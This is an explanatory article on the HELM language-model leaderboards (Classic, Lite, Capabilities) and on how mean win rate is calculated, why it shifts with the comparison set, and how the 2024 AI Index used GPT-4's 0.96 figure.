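# HELM mean win rate as a measure of language model progress

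## HELM and its general-purpose leaderboards

Mean win rate is a measure used to rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is the share of other models that a model outscores on a test, averaged over a set of tests. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, presents it as evidence of AI progress in a bar chart that puts OpenAI's GPT-4 first with 0.96. This score means that GPT-4 outscored an average of about 96% of the other models across the tests, not that it answered 96% of the questions correctly.

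The list is a leaderboard from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a name that refers to both a piece of software and the public rankings based on it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes the software as an open-source Python framework for testing models reproducibly, with a web interface for inspecting individual prompts and responses. CRFM has published three general-purpose leaderboards (Classic, Lite and Capabilities), as well as specialized ones for fields such as medicine and finance.

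### Why Stanford built HELM

Before HELM, developers mostly chose their own tests. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee noted, for example, that the original papers on Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM had no datasets in common. Some models, such as Yandex's YaLM, had essentially no public results. Even after the Stanford team gathered scores from across the literature, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests. The team raised that to 96.0% by running the tests itself.

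Even with a shared dataset, researchers could have published very different scores for the same model, because the wording and layout of a test can greatly change the result. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tried two formats on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage. Meta's OPT (175B) scored 79.1% when each possible ending came in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, which is close to guessing, when all the endings came together in one prompt after five solved examples.

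To fix this, CRFM gave every model the same tests with the same prompts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this can disadvantage some models. For instance, T0++'s developers designed it to work without solved examples, but CRFM tested it with five. A low score under standard conditions may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the prompt suits it badly.

### One question, from prompt to score

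HELM's basic unit is the scenario, a single test such as a set of exam questions or translation tasks. Each scenario is a list of instances, and each instance pairs an input with reference answers. Liang and colleagues give the example of an anatomy question from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The question asks what the body's ability to keep its normal state is called. The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the dataset marks homeostasis as correct.

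The software turns this instance into a prompt. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, followed by five solved questions, each with lettered options and the right letter filled in. The homeostasis question comes last and ends with the word "Answer:". Researchers call this five-shot prompting. A basic language model continues whatever text it receives, so the five worked answers make a single letter the natural continuation. Two settings narrow the output further by making the model return its most likely continuation, instead of sampling at random, and stop after one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

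In the example, the model outputs D with a log probability of −0.26, which is a probability of about 77%. The metric is exact match, which scores an output 1 if it matches the letter of the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the average over all the test questions. In the paper's illustration the score is 0.571, so the model got about 57% of the questions right. Another metric uses probabilities like the 77% to measure whether the model's confidence is justified. Rerunning the test with typos in the questions gives a slightly lower accuracy of 0.551.

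The software compares the model with others only at the last step, when it counts how many of them scored lower on the scenario.

### HELM Classic, November 2022

The first leaderboard, which CRFM later named HELM Classic, launched with 30 models from 12 organizations. They ranged in size from OpenAI's ada, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA, with 530 billion. Two were code-writing models evaluated only on reasoning tests, so the paper's win-rate charts cover the other 28.

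Classic has 16 core scenarios, all in English, and nine test question answering. NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google searches, counts twice, once with the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt and once without. The other seven are NarrativeQA (stories and film scripts), QuAC (questions in a conversation), BoolQ (yes or no), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA (elementary science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU. Two scenarios from the MS MARCO collection test whether a model can rank web passages by relevance to a query. In two more, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, the model summarizes news articles. The last three are IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, CivilComments, where it detects toxic comments, and RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks such as routing bank customers' queries.

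For these scenarios CRFM measured seven kinds of thing:

- Accuracy, an umbrella term for each scenario's usual measure of correctness, such as exact match for multiple choice or word overlap for short answers.
- Calibration: if a model attaches a probability of 0.7 to 1,000 answers, about 700 of them should be right.
- Robustness, the worst-case accuracy when the input contains typos, contractions and the like.
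- Fairness, chiefly the same worst-case measure after a change of dialect or of the gender or race of the people in the text.
- Bias, or how unevenly the model's writing mentions demographic groups and links them to stereotypes.
- Toxicity, the rate at which an automatic detector flags the model's output as abusive.
- Efficiency, covering the energy and carbon cost of training and the time a model takes to respond.

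Some combinations of scenario and metric do not make sense. It is unclear, for example, how a reference summary should change when the article contains typos. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. It computed a separate win rate for every metric except efficiency, so Classic never had one mean win rate per model. T0++ had the worst win rate of any model on toxicity and one of the three best on gender bias.

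The team also ran 26 narrower scenarios on particular skills and risks. It repeated every experiment three times with different solved examples in the prompt to see how much the choice of examples mattered, and for some scenarios it mattered a lot. In total, the evaluation involved 4,939 runs and 12 billion tokens, and required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

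### HELM Lite, December 2023

A year later the same center released a cheaper successor. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues described Classic as elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They dropped calibration and the tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text because many newer models came through commercial interfaces that did not provide probabilities. They also dropped passage ranking with MS MARCO because it was too expensive to run. Lite measures only capabilities, because safety was to have its own benchmark.

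HELM Lite dropped robustness and fairness measurements because they had tracked accuracy closely in Classic. This held for most models, but the Classic paper also reported sharp exceptions. TNLG v2, for example, scored 72.6% on NarrativeQA with clean text and 38.9% with perturbed text. Lite reports only clean-text scores.

Lite also uses only one random seed to choose the solved examples in its prompts, where Classic used three. Liang and colleagues accepted that individual results would be noisier and hoped that the aggregate would stay stable, but they offered no measurement to support that hope. Lite takes at most 1,000 instances from any scenario, the same cap as in the Classic paper's sample settings.

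The savings made room for new subjects. Lite has ten scenarios, counting both versions of NaturalQuestions, and Stanford HAI lists the metric for each:

- Exact match decides the score on OpenBookQA, MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MedQA (US medical licensing questions) and LegalBench (legal interpretation).
- For competition problems from a collection called MATH, the software checks whether the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference.
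- NarrativeQA and the two versions of NaturalQuestions use F1, which rewards overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference.
- WMT14, translation into English, uses BLEU-4, which counts short runs of words that the model's translation shares with a human one.

Several of these are samples of much larger collections. The leaderboard uses five of MMLU's 57 subjects, as Classic does, and five of LegalBench's 162 tasks. The MMLU subjects don't include anatomy, which the worked example above uses.

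Lite launched with 31 models, many of them a new kind of product, the assistant. Classic's five-shot prompts suit models that continue text. Assistants such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude tend to chat, and a chatty reply can fail an exact-match test even when it contains the right answer. For tests that call for a written answer, the team therefore added instructions to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2, telling them to copy the format of the examples. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Liang and colleagues defended the remaining penalties because a program reading the output would need the right format too. That is reasonable for software, but it means a Lite score reflects both what a model knows and how well it follows a format.

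### HELM Capabilities, March 2025

The center started again with new tests for the third leaderboard. Stanford CRFM (2025) chose one scenario for each of five abilities, looking for recent, good-quality tests that were not yet saturated. A test is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The launch covered 22 models, mostly the flagships of large developers.

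MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question. GPQA tests reasoning with 448 graduate-level questions. Both use zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model receives no solved examples and writes out its reasoning step by step. A script then searches the text for the model's final answer. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas or a length limit. For example, a 316-word blog post fails if the request was for fewer than 300 words. The score is IFEval's strict accuracy measure.

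The remaining two scenarios have no such mechanical check, so other language models act as judges. WildBench consists of requests from real users. Three judges (versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each rate a reply from 1 to 10 against a checklist. CRFM averages the ratings and rescales them so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, which turns a 7 into about 0.67. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Three judges decide whether the model's answer matches the reference answer, and the score is the average of their votes.

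Stanford CRFM notes that a model used as a judge may favor models similar to itself, and gives this as one reason for using three judges. This only partly solves the problem, since one of the judges, Llama 3.1 405B, was also in the ranking. On Omni-MATH, the team had to replace the official judging instructions after human checks showed that they led judges to misgrade long, wrong answers.

Answer format caused problems again with GPQA. The official prompt specifies the form of the closing sentence, but models kept adding bold type or stray symbols that the official script could not parse. CRFM rewrote the script to accept these answers, whereas Lite would have marked some of them down.

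Outside HELM, models were still being tested under incompatible conditions. Stanford CRFM found four different MMLU-Pro scores for one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B: 0.514 on one outside leaderboard, 0.553 on HELM, 0.581 from the developer and 0.716 on the test's own leaderboard.

### Why the three do not form one series

Capabilities also replaced mean win rate with mean score, the plain average of a model's scenario scores, as the basis for ranking models. Even without that change, the three sets of results would not form one continuous series.

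| | Classic | Lite | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2022 | December 2023 | March 2025 |
| Scenarios | 16 core, plus 26 narrower ones | 10, of which 5 are among Classic's core scenarios and 2 (GSM8K and MATH) among its narrower ones | 5, none of them in Classic or Lite |
| Prompting | Five solved examples, three draws | Five solved examples, one draw, extra instructions for assistants | No solved examples on multiple choice, reasoning in writing |
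| Models at launch | 30 | 31, of which 1 was also in Classic | 22, none of them in the earlier launches |
| Ranking figure | Mean win rate | Mean win rate | Mean score |

No scenario, prompting method or launch model is common to Classic, Lite and Capabilities. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is the only model in the launches of both Classic and Lite, and it was compared with different models on mostly different tests. Because the model itself was the same, any change in its mean win rate between the two would come from those differences. A chart running from Classic's top figure through Lite's to that of Capabilities would join three different quantities.

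### Maintenance mode since June 2026

Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026, the center adds no new features to HELM and no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Existing results stay online, and volunteers maintain the code when they have time. They still welcome code that adds widely used models and tests, so researchers can run HELM on newer models, though the scores will not appear on the official leaderboards. Some scenarios may also break as companies retire models or change the interfaces the software depends on.

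## How mean win rate is calculated and why it shifts with the comparison set

When a new model joins a leaderboard that uses mean win rate, the figures of the models already there usually change, although nobody has tested them again. The reason lies in the formula. For n models, each with n − 1 rivals, and S scenarios:

mean win rate = (1/S) × sum over scenarios of [models outscored ÷ (n − 1)]

At Lite's launch, a model that outscored 24 of the 30 other models on MedQA would have had a win rate of 0.8 on that scenario. Outscoring one more model on any one of the ten scenarios would have raised its mean win rate by 1/300, or about 0.003.

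### Ties, missing results and grouped datasets

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023), an IBM Research study of how to run HELM with less computation, formally defines mean win rate. Its definition requires a strictly higher score for a win, so when two models tie, neither gets the win.

If a model has no result on a scenario, the formula leaves that scenario out of the model's average. Liang and colleagues attribute the missing 4.0% of Classic's core results to technical issues with specific models, so there is no sign that anyone left out bad scores on purpose. A missing result can still help a model a great deal. Perlitz and colleagues imagine a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, and a rival with 0.8 on all three. The rival leads by 0.8 to 0.6 when the results are complete, but the first model leads by 0.9 to 0.8 if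 its zero is missing.

Some scenarios also contain several datasets, as MMLU does with its five subjects. HELM averages a model's scores within each scenario before comparing models, so the grouping of datasets affects which model wins. Suppose four datasets each count as a scenario, and two models each win two of them by the same margin. Both have a mean win rate of 0.5. If the two datasets that the first model won are combined into one scenario, its mean win rate falls to 0.33 and the other model's rises to 0.67. Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's test material at random and found that treating every dataset as its own scenario cut the chance of a pair of top models swapping places from 22% to 14%.

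### Why CRFM chose it

In the post that launched HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues considered averaging the scores. An average is easy to understand and means something on its own, but they thought it "dubious semantically" to average different metrics. For example, there is no clear way to convert correct science answers on OpenBookQA into an amount of overlap with a human translation. Counting wins avoids this problem because it uses only which of two models did better on each scenario.

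A second argument for counting wins is that a test with widely spread scores can dominate an average. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) sets out this argument while criticizing both averaging and counting wins. If models range from 0.10 to 0.90 in mathematics but only from 0.15 to 0.25 in translation, the average will mostly follow mathematics. Mean win rate gives both tests the same weight.

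CRFM warns in its HELM Lite post that a mean win rate "cannot be interpreted in isolation" and depends on all the models in the comparison set. This dependence causes most of the problems with using mean win rate to track progress.

### The average never moves

In a scenario without ties, each pair of models produces exactly one win, so n models produce n(n − 1)/2 wins in total. Each model faces n − 1 rivals, so dividing the total by n − 1 and then by n gives an average win rate of 0.5. This is true of every scenario, so the average mean win rate across the whole leaderboard is also 0.5, or lower if there are ties.

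The average mean win rate is therefore 0.5 whether the leaderboard consists of the weakest models of 2022 or the strongest of 2026. If every model gained ten percentage points on every scenario, each would still beat the same models as before, and every mean win rate would stay the same. One model's mean win rate can rise only if another's falls, unless the rise comes from breaking a tie.

### What one new model does

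Call a model's mean win rate w. Among n models it has n − 1 rivals and beats w(n − 1) of them on an average scenario. Now add one model, and let x be the share of scenarios on which the old model beats the new one. The old model's wins per scenario rise by x and its rivals rise to n, so its new mean win rate is

(w(n − 1) + x) / n = w + (x − w)/n

Adding a model to a comparison of n models changes an existing model's mean win rate by (x − w)/n, where w is its current mean win rate and x is the share of scenarios on which it beats the newcomer. A leading model can therefore lose much more than it can gain. A model with a mean win rate of 0.96 among 30 models loses 0.032 if the newcomer beats it on every scenario, but gains only about 0.001 if it beats the newcomer on every scenario.

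Adding models to the comparison can change a model's mean win rate even when its own answers stay the same. A model with a mean win rate of 0.96 in a set of 30 beats an average of 27.84 of its 29 rivals per scenario. If 30 models that beat it in every scenario are added, it keeps those wins but now has 59 rivals, so its mean win rate falls to about 0.47. If a model at 0.50 is instead joined by 30 models that it beats in every scenario, its mean win rate rises to about 0.75.

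### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

If a newcomer moved every old model by the same amount, the ranking would at least survive. It doesn't, because x differs from model to model. Here are three models on five scenarios:

| | Order, best to worst | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios | A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two scenarios | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
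| Mean over all five | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B is in first place. Removing C from the leaderboard leaves only the comparison between A and B. A scores higher on three of the five scenarios, so it now leads with a mean win rate of 0.6 to B's 0.4. The order of A and B has changed although their scenario scores have not, which is called a rank reversal.

Including C, the weakest of the three models, puts B ahead of A. B beats C on all five scenarios, while A beats C on only three, and those two extra wins outweigh B's narrow loss to A.

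The same thing can happen when a company releases a model in several sizes. A smaller version that loses to the larger one on every scenario, but beats some competitors on some scenarios, can raise the larger one's ranking. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model scores 12, 12 and 8 on three scenarios and another scores 10, 10 and 10. The first wins two scenarios and leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding a third model that scores 9, 9 and 9 brings the first two level at 0.67. Adding a fourth with the same scores as the third puts the second model ahead by 0.78 to 0.67.

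### The same rule in voting theory

Mean win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate below it. On a leaderboard the models are the candidates and the scenarios are the voters. In the table above, B has seven points, A six and C two. Dividing by ten, the most that any model could earn, gives the mean win rates. As Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note, the two methods produce identical rankings. (Missing results break the match, since a model with a gap has fewer voters.)

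The Borda count violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters compare those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can always satisfy this condition along with some other modest ones. In Zhang and Hardt's restatement of the theorem for leaderboards, the other conditions are that the method must handle every possible set of rankings, place one model above another if it does better on every test, and not let a single test always decide the outcome. Mean win rate meets these conditions, so it must violate independence.

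Other ways of combining rankings have their own drawbacks. Pairwise majority, for example, places A above B if A does better on more of the tests. In the five-scenario example it puts A first with or without C. But the pairwise results can form a cycle, and then no ranking can agree with all of them. Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle on the formal logic questions of MMLU, using HELM's data on accuracy, running time and answer length. GPT-4 beat Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

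Such circles are less common when the measures mostly agree. Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of measures, mostly on small groups of models, and got a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy measures and 80.84% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

The Borda count also has defenders. *Metritocracy* (2025), a paper on choosing small sets of metrics, cites a proposal to use it to approximate the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on as few pairs as possible. That goal is sensible when the set of candidates is fixed, but a leaderboard keeps adding new ones.

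### A hair's breadth counts as much as a mile

Mean win rate avoids combining scores in different units by counting only which model scored higher, so it ignores the size of every lead. Suppose a leaderboard has ten models and ten scenarios, and on one scenario the models score 0.800, 0.801, and so on up to 0.809. If the lowest model gains 0.010, it passes all nine others. Its win rate on that scenario rises from 0 to 1, which adds 0.10 to its mean win rate, while its mean score rises by only 0.001.

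A large improvement can also leave mean win rate unchanged. If the lowest model had improved from 0.200 to 0.799, it would have nearly caught up with the others, and its mean score would have risen by about 0.06. Its mean win rate would have stayed the same because it would still have beaten no other model.

HELM Lite uses at most 1,000 questions per test, and on a test of that size a gain of 0.010 is ten more correct answers. A gain that small could be due to chance, since the standard error of a score near 80% is about 0.013. As a test approaches saturation, models' scores bunch together near the top, and differences of this size can decide many of the wins.

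### What happened on HELM's own data

Perlitz and colleagues found a reversal like those in the invented examples among the real results of 37 models on Classic's 16 core scenarios. The top two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, swapped places depending on whether Cohere Medium, a weaker model, was in the comparison set.

Perlitz and colleagues describe this as the expected case, since companies commonly release one model in several sizes with similar strengths. They add that someone could exploit it by submitting many near copies of a model, each with one wrong sentence per scenario, but they don't suggest that anyone has. The paper gives one example of a swap and no overall rate, so it offers limited evidence of how often reversals happen by accident.

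Zhang and Hardt measured how much adding models to the comparison set could change the order of the top models. They used HELM leaderboards of 67 models for accuracy (16 tests), fairness (14 tests) and robustness (14 tests). On each leaderboard, they first ranked the top 20% of models among themselves. For accuracy, this group had 13 models, including Llama 2 (70B) and text-davinci-003. They then used an algorithm to search the remaining 80% for the models that would most change the top group's order when added. The added models changed the order substantially on the accuracy leaderboard.

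The same test covered seven leaderboards for image generators and one for code-writing models. The effect was measured as the largest change in any one model's rank, divided by the largest change possible. On more than half of the 11 leaderboards, the result was at least 0.5. In a group of 13 models, 0.5 means a move of six places. For the image generators, where the top group had only about five models, it means a move of only two places.

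These results come from a deliberate search for the worst selection, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard would probably do less harm. But the algorithm does not always find the worst selection, so the true maximum could be higher.

Zhang and Hardt also found that leaderboards whose tests disagreed more about the ranking tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 to 0.61 depending on the measure of instability. This makes sense because if every test ranked the models in the same order, adding another model could not reverse that order. HELM's designers wanted varied tests, and at Lite's launch different models led on different scenarios. That variety makes the leaderboard informative, but it also makes reversals possible. The strength of the correlation is uncertain, though, because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores before they could measure disagreement.

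In the most recent test, Gordienko and colleagues took 15 of the most accurate models with complete data for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and ranked them by average position on accuracy, running time and answer length. They then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a case where this changed the order of the models already on the list. On high school world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind both.

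The figure of 44 out of 57 would be too high an estimate for Classic or Lite. Fast models are often less accurate, so rankings by accuracy and by speed disagree far more than rankings by two question-answering tests. Each measure also has a lot of influence when there are only three. The study does show that a single weak model can be enough to change a ranking, without an algorithm to choose a whole group of them.

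### Would a large or fixed comparison set help?

The effect of adding a single model shrinks as the leaderboard grows. If A leads B by d in mean win rate among n models, a newcomer reverses their order only if the share of scenarios on which B beats it exceeds A's share by more than (n − 1)d. With Lite's 31 models and a lead of 0.01, the difference must exceed 0.3, so B would need at least four more wins against the newcomer than A across the ten scenarios. With a lead of 0.05, the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

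But similar models are often added together. At Lite's launch, for example, Llama 2, AI21's J2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each came in three sizes. Adding four models would overturn even the lead of 0.05 if B had four more wins than A against them. Zhang and Hardt also suggest that rankings could become less stable as the number of candidate models grows, because more combinations of models could disturb them.

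The broad order of models is more reliable than their exact ranks. When Perlitz and colleagues redrew the test questions, neighboring models often swapped places, but models two places apart did so less than 5% of the time on average, even with a quarter of the usual computation. They varied the questions rather than the comparison set, so this is only indirect evidence that the broad order holds when the comparison set changes. Still, it suggests that a model in fifth place is better than one in thirtieth, even if the order of first and second is uncertain.

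A large comparison set helps much less for measuring progress. It keeps a model's mean win rate steady if the new models are about as good as those already there, because x is then close to w on average and the shifts cancel out. But new language models tend to be better than old ones, so x is usually below w for an old model, and its mean win rate drifts down year after year. A larger set makes the drop per new model smaller but doesn't stop the decline.

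Fixing the comparison set stops the drift. Stanford CRFM in effect did this when it ended new evaluations in June 2026, so adding a model can no longer reverse the published rankings. But those rankings also can't include later models. To rate later models, a researcher could keep the old ones as permanent opponents and calculate the share of them that each new model beats. Adding a second new model would then not change the first one's win rate, and the average for new models could rise above 0.5 as they improved.

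The choice of opponents would still matter, since a different fixed set could reverse the order of two new models. Scores would also have a ceiling, because a model that beats every old opponent on every scenario scores 1.0, and so does every better model after it. GPT-4 already scored 0.96 in the chart from the 2024 AI Index, which left little room to record further progress against opponents of that generation.

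## The leading results from 2022 to 2026 and their use in the AI Index

A different model led each of HELM's three general leaderboards at launch.

| Leaderboard | Date | Models compared | Leader | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, original paper | November 2022 | 28 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Separate win rates for accuracy, robustness and fairness | First on all three |
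| Lite v1.0.0 | December 2023 | 31 | GPT-4 (0613) (OpenAI) | Mean win rate | 0.96 |
| Capabilities v1.0.0 | March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Mean score | 0.679 |

The step from 0.96 to 0.679 is not a decline, because the two figures measure different things.

CRFM updated all three leaderboards after these dates. *HELM Benchmark*, an online reference article on systems-analysis.ru, lists the latest releases as Classic v0.4.0 (November 2023), Lite v1.13.0 (January 2025) and Capabilities v1.15.0 (November 2025). CRFM stopped adding evaluations in June 2026, so models released in 2026 are not officially ranked on any of them.

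Stanford HAI charted the top ten on Lite, and Stanford CRFM published the top ten on Capabilities:

| Place | Lite v1.0.0, mean win rate | Capabilities v1.0.0, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0613), 0.96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.679 |
| 2 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview), 0.83 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.674 |
| 3 | Palmyra X V3 (72B), 0.82 | DeepSeek v3, 0.665 |
| 4 | Palmyra X V2 (33B), 0.78 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.657 |
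| 5 | PaLM 2 (Unicorn), 0.78 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.653 |
| 6 | Yi (34B), 0.77 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 0.642 |
| 7 | Mixtral (8x7B), 0.73 | GPT-4o, 0.634 |
| 8 | Claude v1.3, 0.72 | Llama 3.1 (405B), 0.618 |
| 9 | PaLM 2 (Bison), 0.69 | Palmyra-X-004, 0.609 |
| 10 | Claude 2.0, 0.68 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.609 |

The top ten models span 0.28 in mean win rate on HELM Lite and only 0.07 in mean score on HELM Capabilities. Win rates spread out even when test scores are close, because any difference in score, however small, counts as a full win for one model and a loss for the other. The wider span on Lite therefore doesn't mean that the models of 2023 differed more in ability.

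### The 2022 leader a year later

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 led Classic's accuracy ranking in 2022, but in later data its first place depended on the comparison set.

Lite shows progress more clearly, because text-davinci-002, the 2022 leader, was evaluated on the same ten tests as 30 other models. By December 2023 it ranked below the top ten, so its mean win rate was at most 0.68. None of the top ten models had been in Classic's original comparison. This is evidence of progress, although win rates don't measure how many more questions the newer models got right.

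### GPT-4's 0.96 and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.83

At its launch, HELM Lite compared each model with 30 others on ten scenarios, making 300 comparisons per model. GPT-4 won about 288 of its comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer and cheaper version, won about 249. GPT-4's lead of 0.13 in mean win rate was larger than the gap between second and eighth place.

GPT-4 did not lead on most of the individual tests, however. Stanford HAI listed the best model on each:

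| Scenario | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.93 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.71 |
| MMLU | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.74 |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.96 |
| MATH | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 |
| MedQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.82 |
| NarrativeQA | Yi (34B) | 0.78 |
| NaturalQuestions, without the passage | Llama 2 (70B) | 0.46 |
| NaturalQuestions, with the passage | PaLM 2 (Bison) | 0.81 |
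| WMT14 | Palmyra X V3 (72B) | 0.26 |

GPT-4 led four scenarios. On the other six, an average of only about two models matched or beat it, for a total of about 12 missed wins. GPT-4 Turbo missed about 51 wins across the eight scenarios it didn't lead, so an average of more than six models matched or beat it there.

Liang and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's lower position to its following instructions less well. They don't break this down by scenario, but the results are consistent with it. GPT-4 Turbo had the best scores in competition mathematics and medicine, so it was a capable model, and correct answers lose marks on Lite if they are in the wrong format.

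The Chatbot Arena ranking in the 2024 AI Index supports this explanation. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer, so a chatty answer carries no automatic penalty. After more than 200,000 votes, GPT-4 Turbo was first and GPT-4 (0613) was third, behind an older version of GPT-4. The order of the two models on Lite therefore probably reflects the test format more than their usefulness to people.

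Anthropic's models also appear to get worse with each version on Lite. Claude v1.3 has a mean win rate of 0.72, Claude 2.0 has 0.68, and Claude 2.1 is outside the top ten. Format is a less convincing explanation here, because Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred the first Claude to Claude 2.0, and Claude 2.0 to Claude 2.1.

Liang and colleagues were surprised by how well Writer's Palmyra models and 01.AI's Yi performed, since they are much smaller than their closest rivals. They warned against reading too much into the rankings because HELM Lite does not test open-ended requests.

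### GPT-4 in later releases of Lite

The "0613" in the model's name marks the version of June 13, 2023. A dated version should stay the same, so a change in its mean win rate between HELM releases would not normally mean that the model had changed.

HELM Lite's ten scenarios stayed the same for at least ten months. A Stanford NLP file listing for Lite v1.9.0, dated October 2024, has results for the same ten as the launch version. If a model in a later release scores above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.82 on MedQA, and the questions and prompts are unchanged, then models have improved on MedQA.

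GPT-4's 0.96 offers no such fixed point, because stronger newcomers would lower it even if none of GPT-4's answers changed.

The highest mean win rate is just as hard to compare across releases, because it can fall even as the best models improve. A later leader could outscore GPT-4 on every scenario and still have a mean win rate below 0.96, because it would also be compared with strong new models that were not included when GPT-4 received that score.

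### Mean scores on Capabilities

Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.005 in mean score on HELM Capabilities in March 2025. The leaderboard uses 1,000 items each from MMLU-Pro, WildBench and Omni-MATH, 541 from IFEval and 448 from GPQA. With samples of this size, the standard error of one model's mean score can be as high as 0.008, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

No model was best on all five tests. Stanford CRFM credits Gemini 2.0 Flash's first place mainly to its result on Omni-MATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Palmyra-X-004 on IFEval, and DeepSeek v3 on WildBench. DeepSeek v3 was also the highest-ranked model with publicly available weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently.

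Because a mean score depends only on a model's own results, the gap between an older model and its successor can count as progress on these tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.609 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.679, a gain of 0.070 that is far too large to result from the choice of questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 0.021 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain because it is less than twice the largest standard error the difference could have, about 0.012.

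The launch post is also inconsistent about which versions CRFM tested. Its list of models includes the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but its ranking gives the October and November versions. Anyone who wants to measure improvement between versions should check the individual results on the leaderboard.

The same reasoning applies to later releases of Capabilities, where a rise in the top mean score would be progress on fixed tests if CRFM kept the same questions, prompts and scoring. This is easiest to establish for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, where a script does the scoring. On WildBench and Omni-MATH, replacing one of the judge models could change the scores even if the answers stayed the same.

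A higher mean score on another HELM leaderboard is not evidence of progress on Capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports a mean score of 0.786 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, the best model there with public weights. That score is an average over seven Arabic-language tests, so it does not show progress over Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.679 on Capabilities.

Older and newer models on the Arabic leaderboard can be compared with each other because they were all scored on the same tests. Models built specifically for Arabic did worse than general multilingual ones. Stanford CRFM suggests age as a possible reason, since the newest family of Arabic-specific models dated from October 2024, more than a year before the leaderboard. The result doesn't separate the effect of age from that of specialization. The leaderboard also leaves out models whose written reasoning can't be switched off, so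 its top score may understate what the best models of late 2025 could do in Arabic.

### The AI Index in 2024

The 2024 report lists HELM among the benchmarks new to that edition, which suggests that the 2023 edition had no mean win rate to compare with GPT-4's 0.96. That win rate is the main result of the report's section on HELM, but it isn't among the eight highlights at the start of the chapter.

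Stanford HAI writes that HELM uses mean win rate to "track average performance across all scenarios", which better describes a mean score. The ten leading scores in the scenario table above average 0.73, but a single model with all ten would have a mean win rate of 1.0, without ties. GPT-4 led only four scenarios, so its mean score must have been below 0.73, while the chart gives its mean win rate as 0.96.

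On the same page, 0.96 is also GPT-4's score on OpenBookQA, where it means that the model answered 96% of the questions correctly. A reader could easily take the mean win rate to be a percentage of correct answers too.

The chapter lists HELM among the new benchmarks it uses to track progress, but its HELM chart has no time axis. The chart ranks ten models from a single release, using data that Stanford HAI collected in January 2024. The MMLU chart that follows covers several years and shows the best average accuracy reaching 90.0% with Google's Gemini Ultra, 57.6 percentage points higher than in 2019. Readers can see improvement in the MMLU chart because it plots the share of correct answers for each year.

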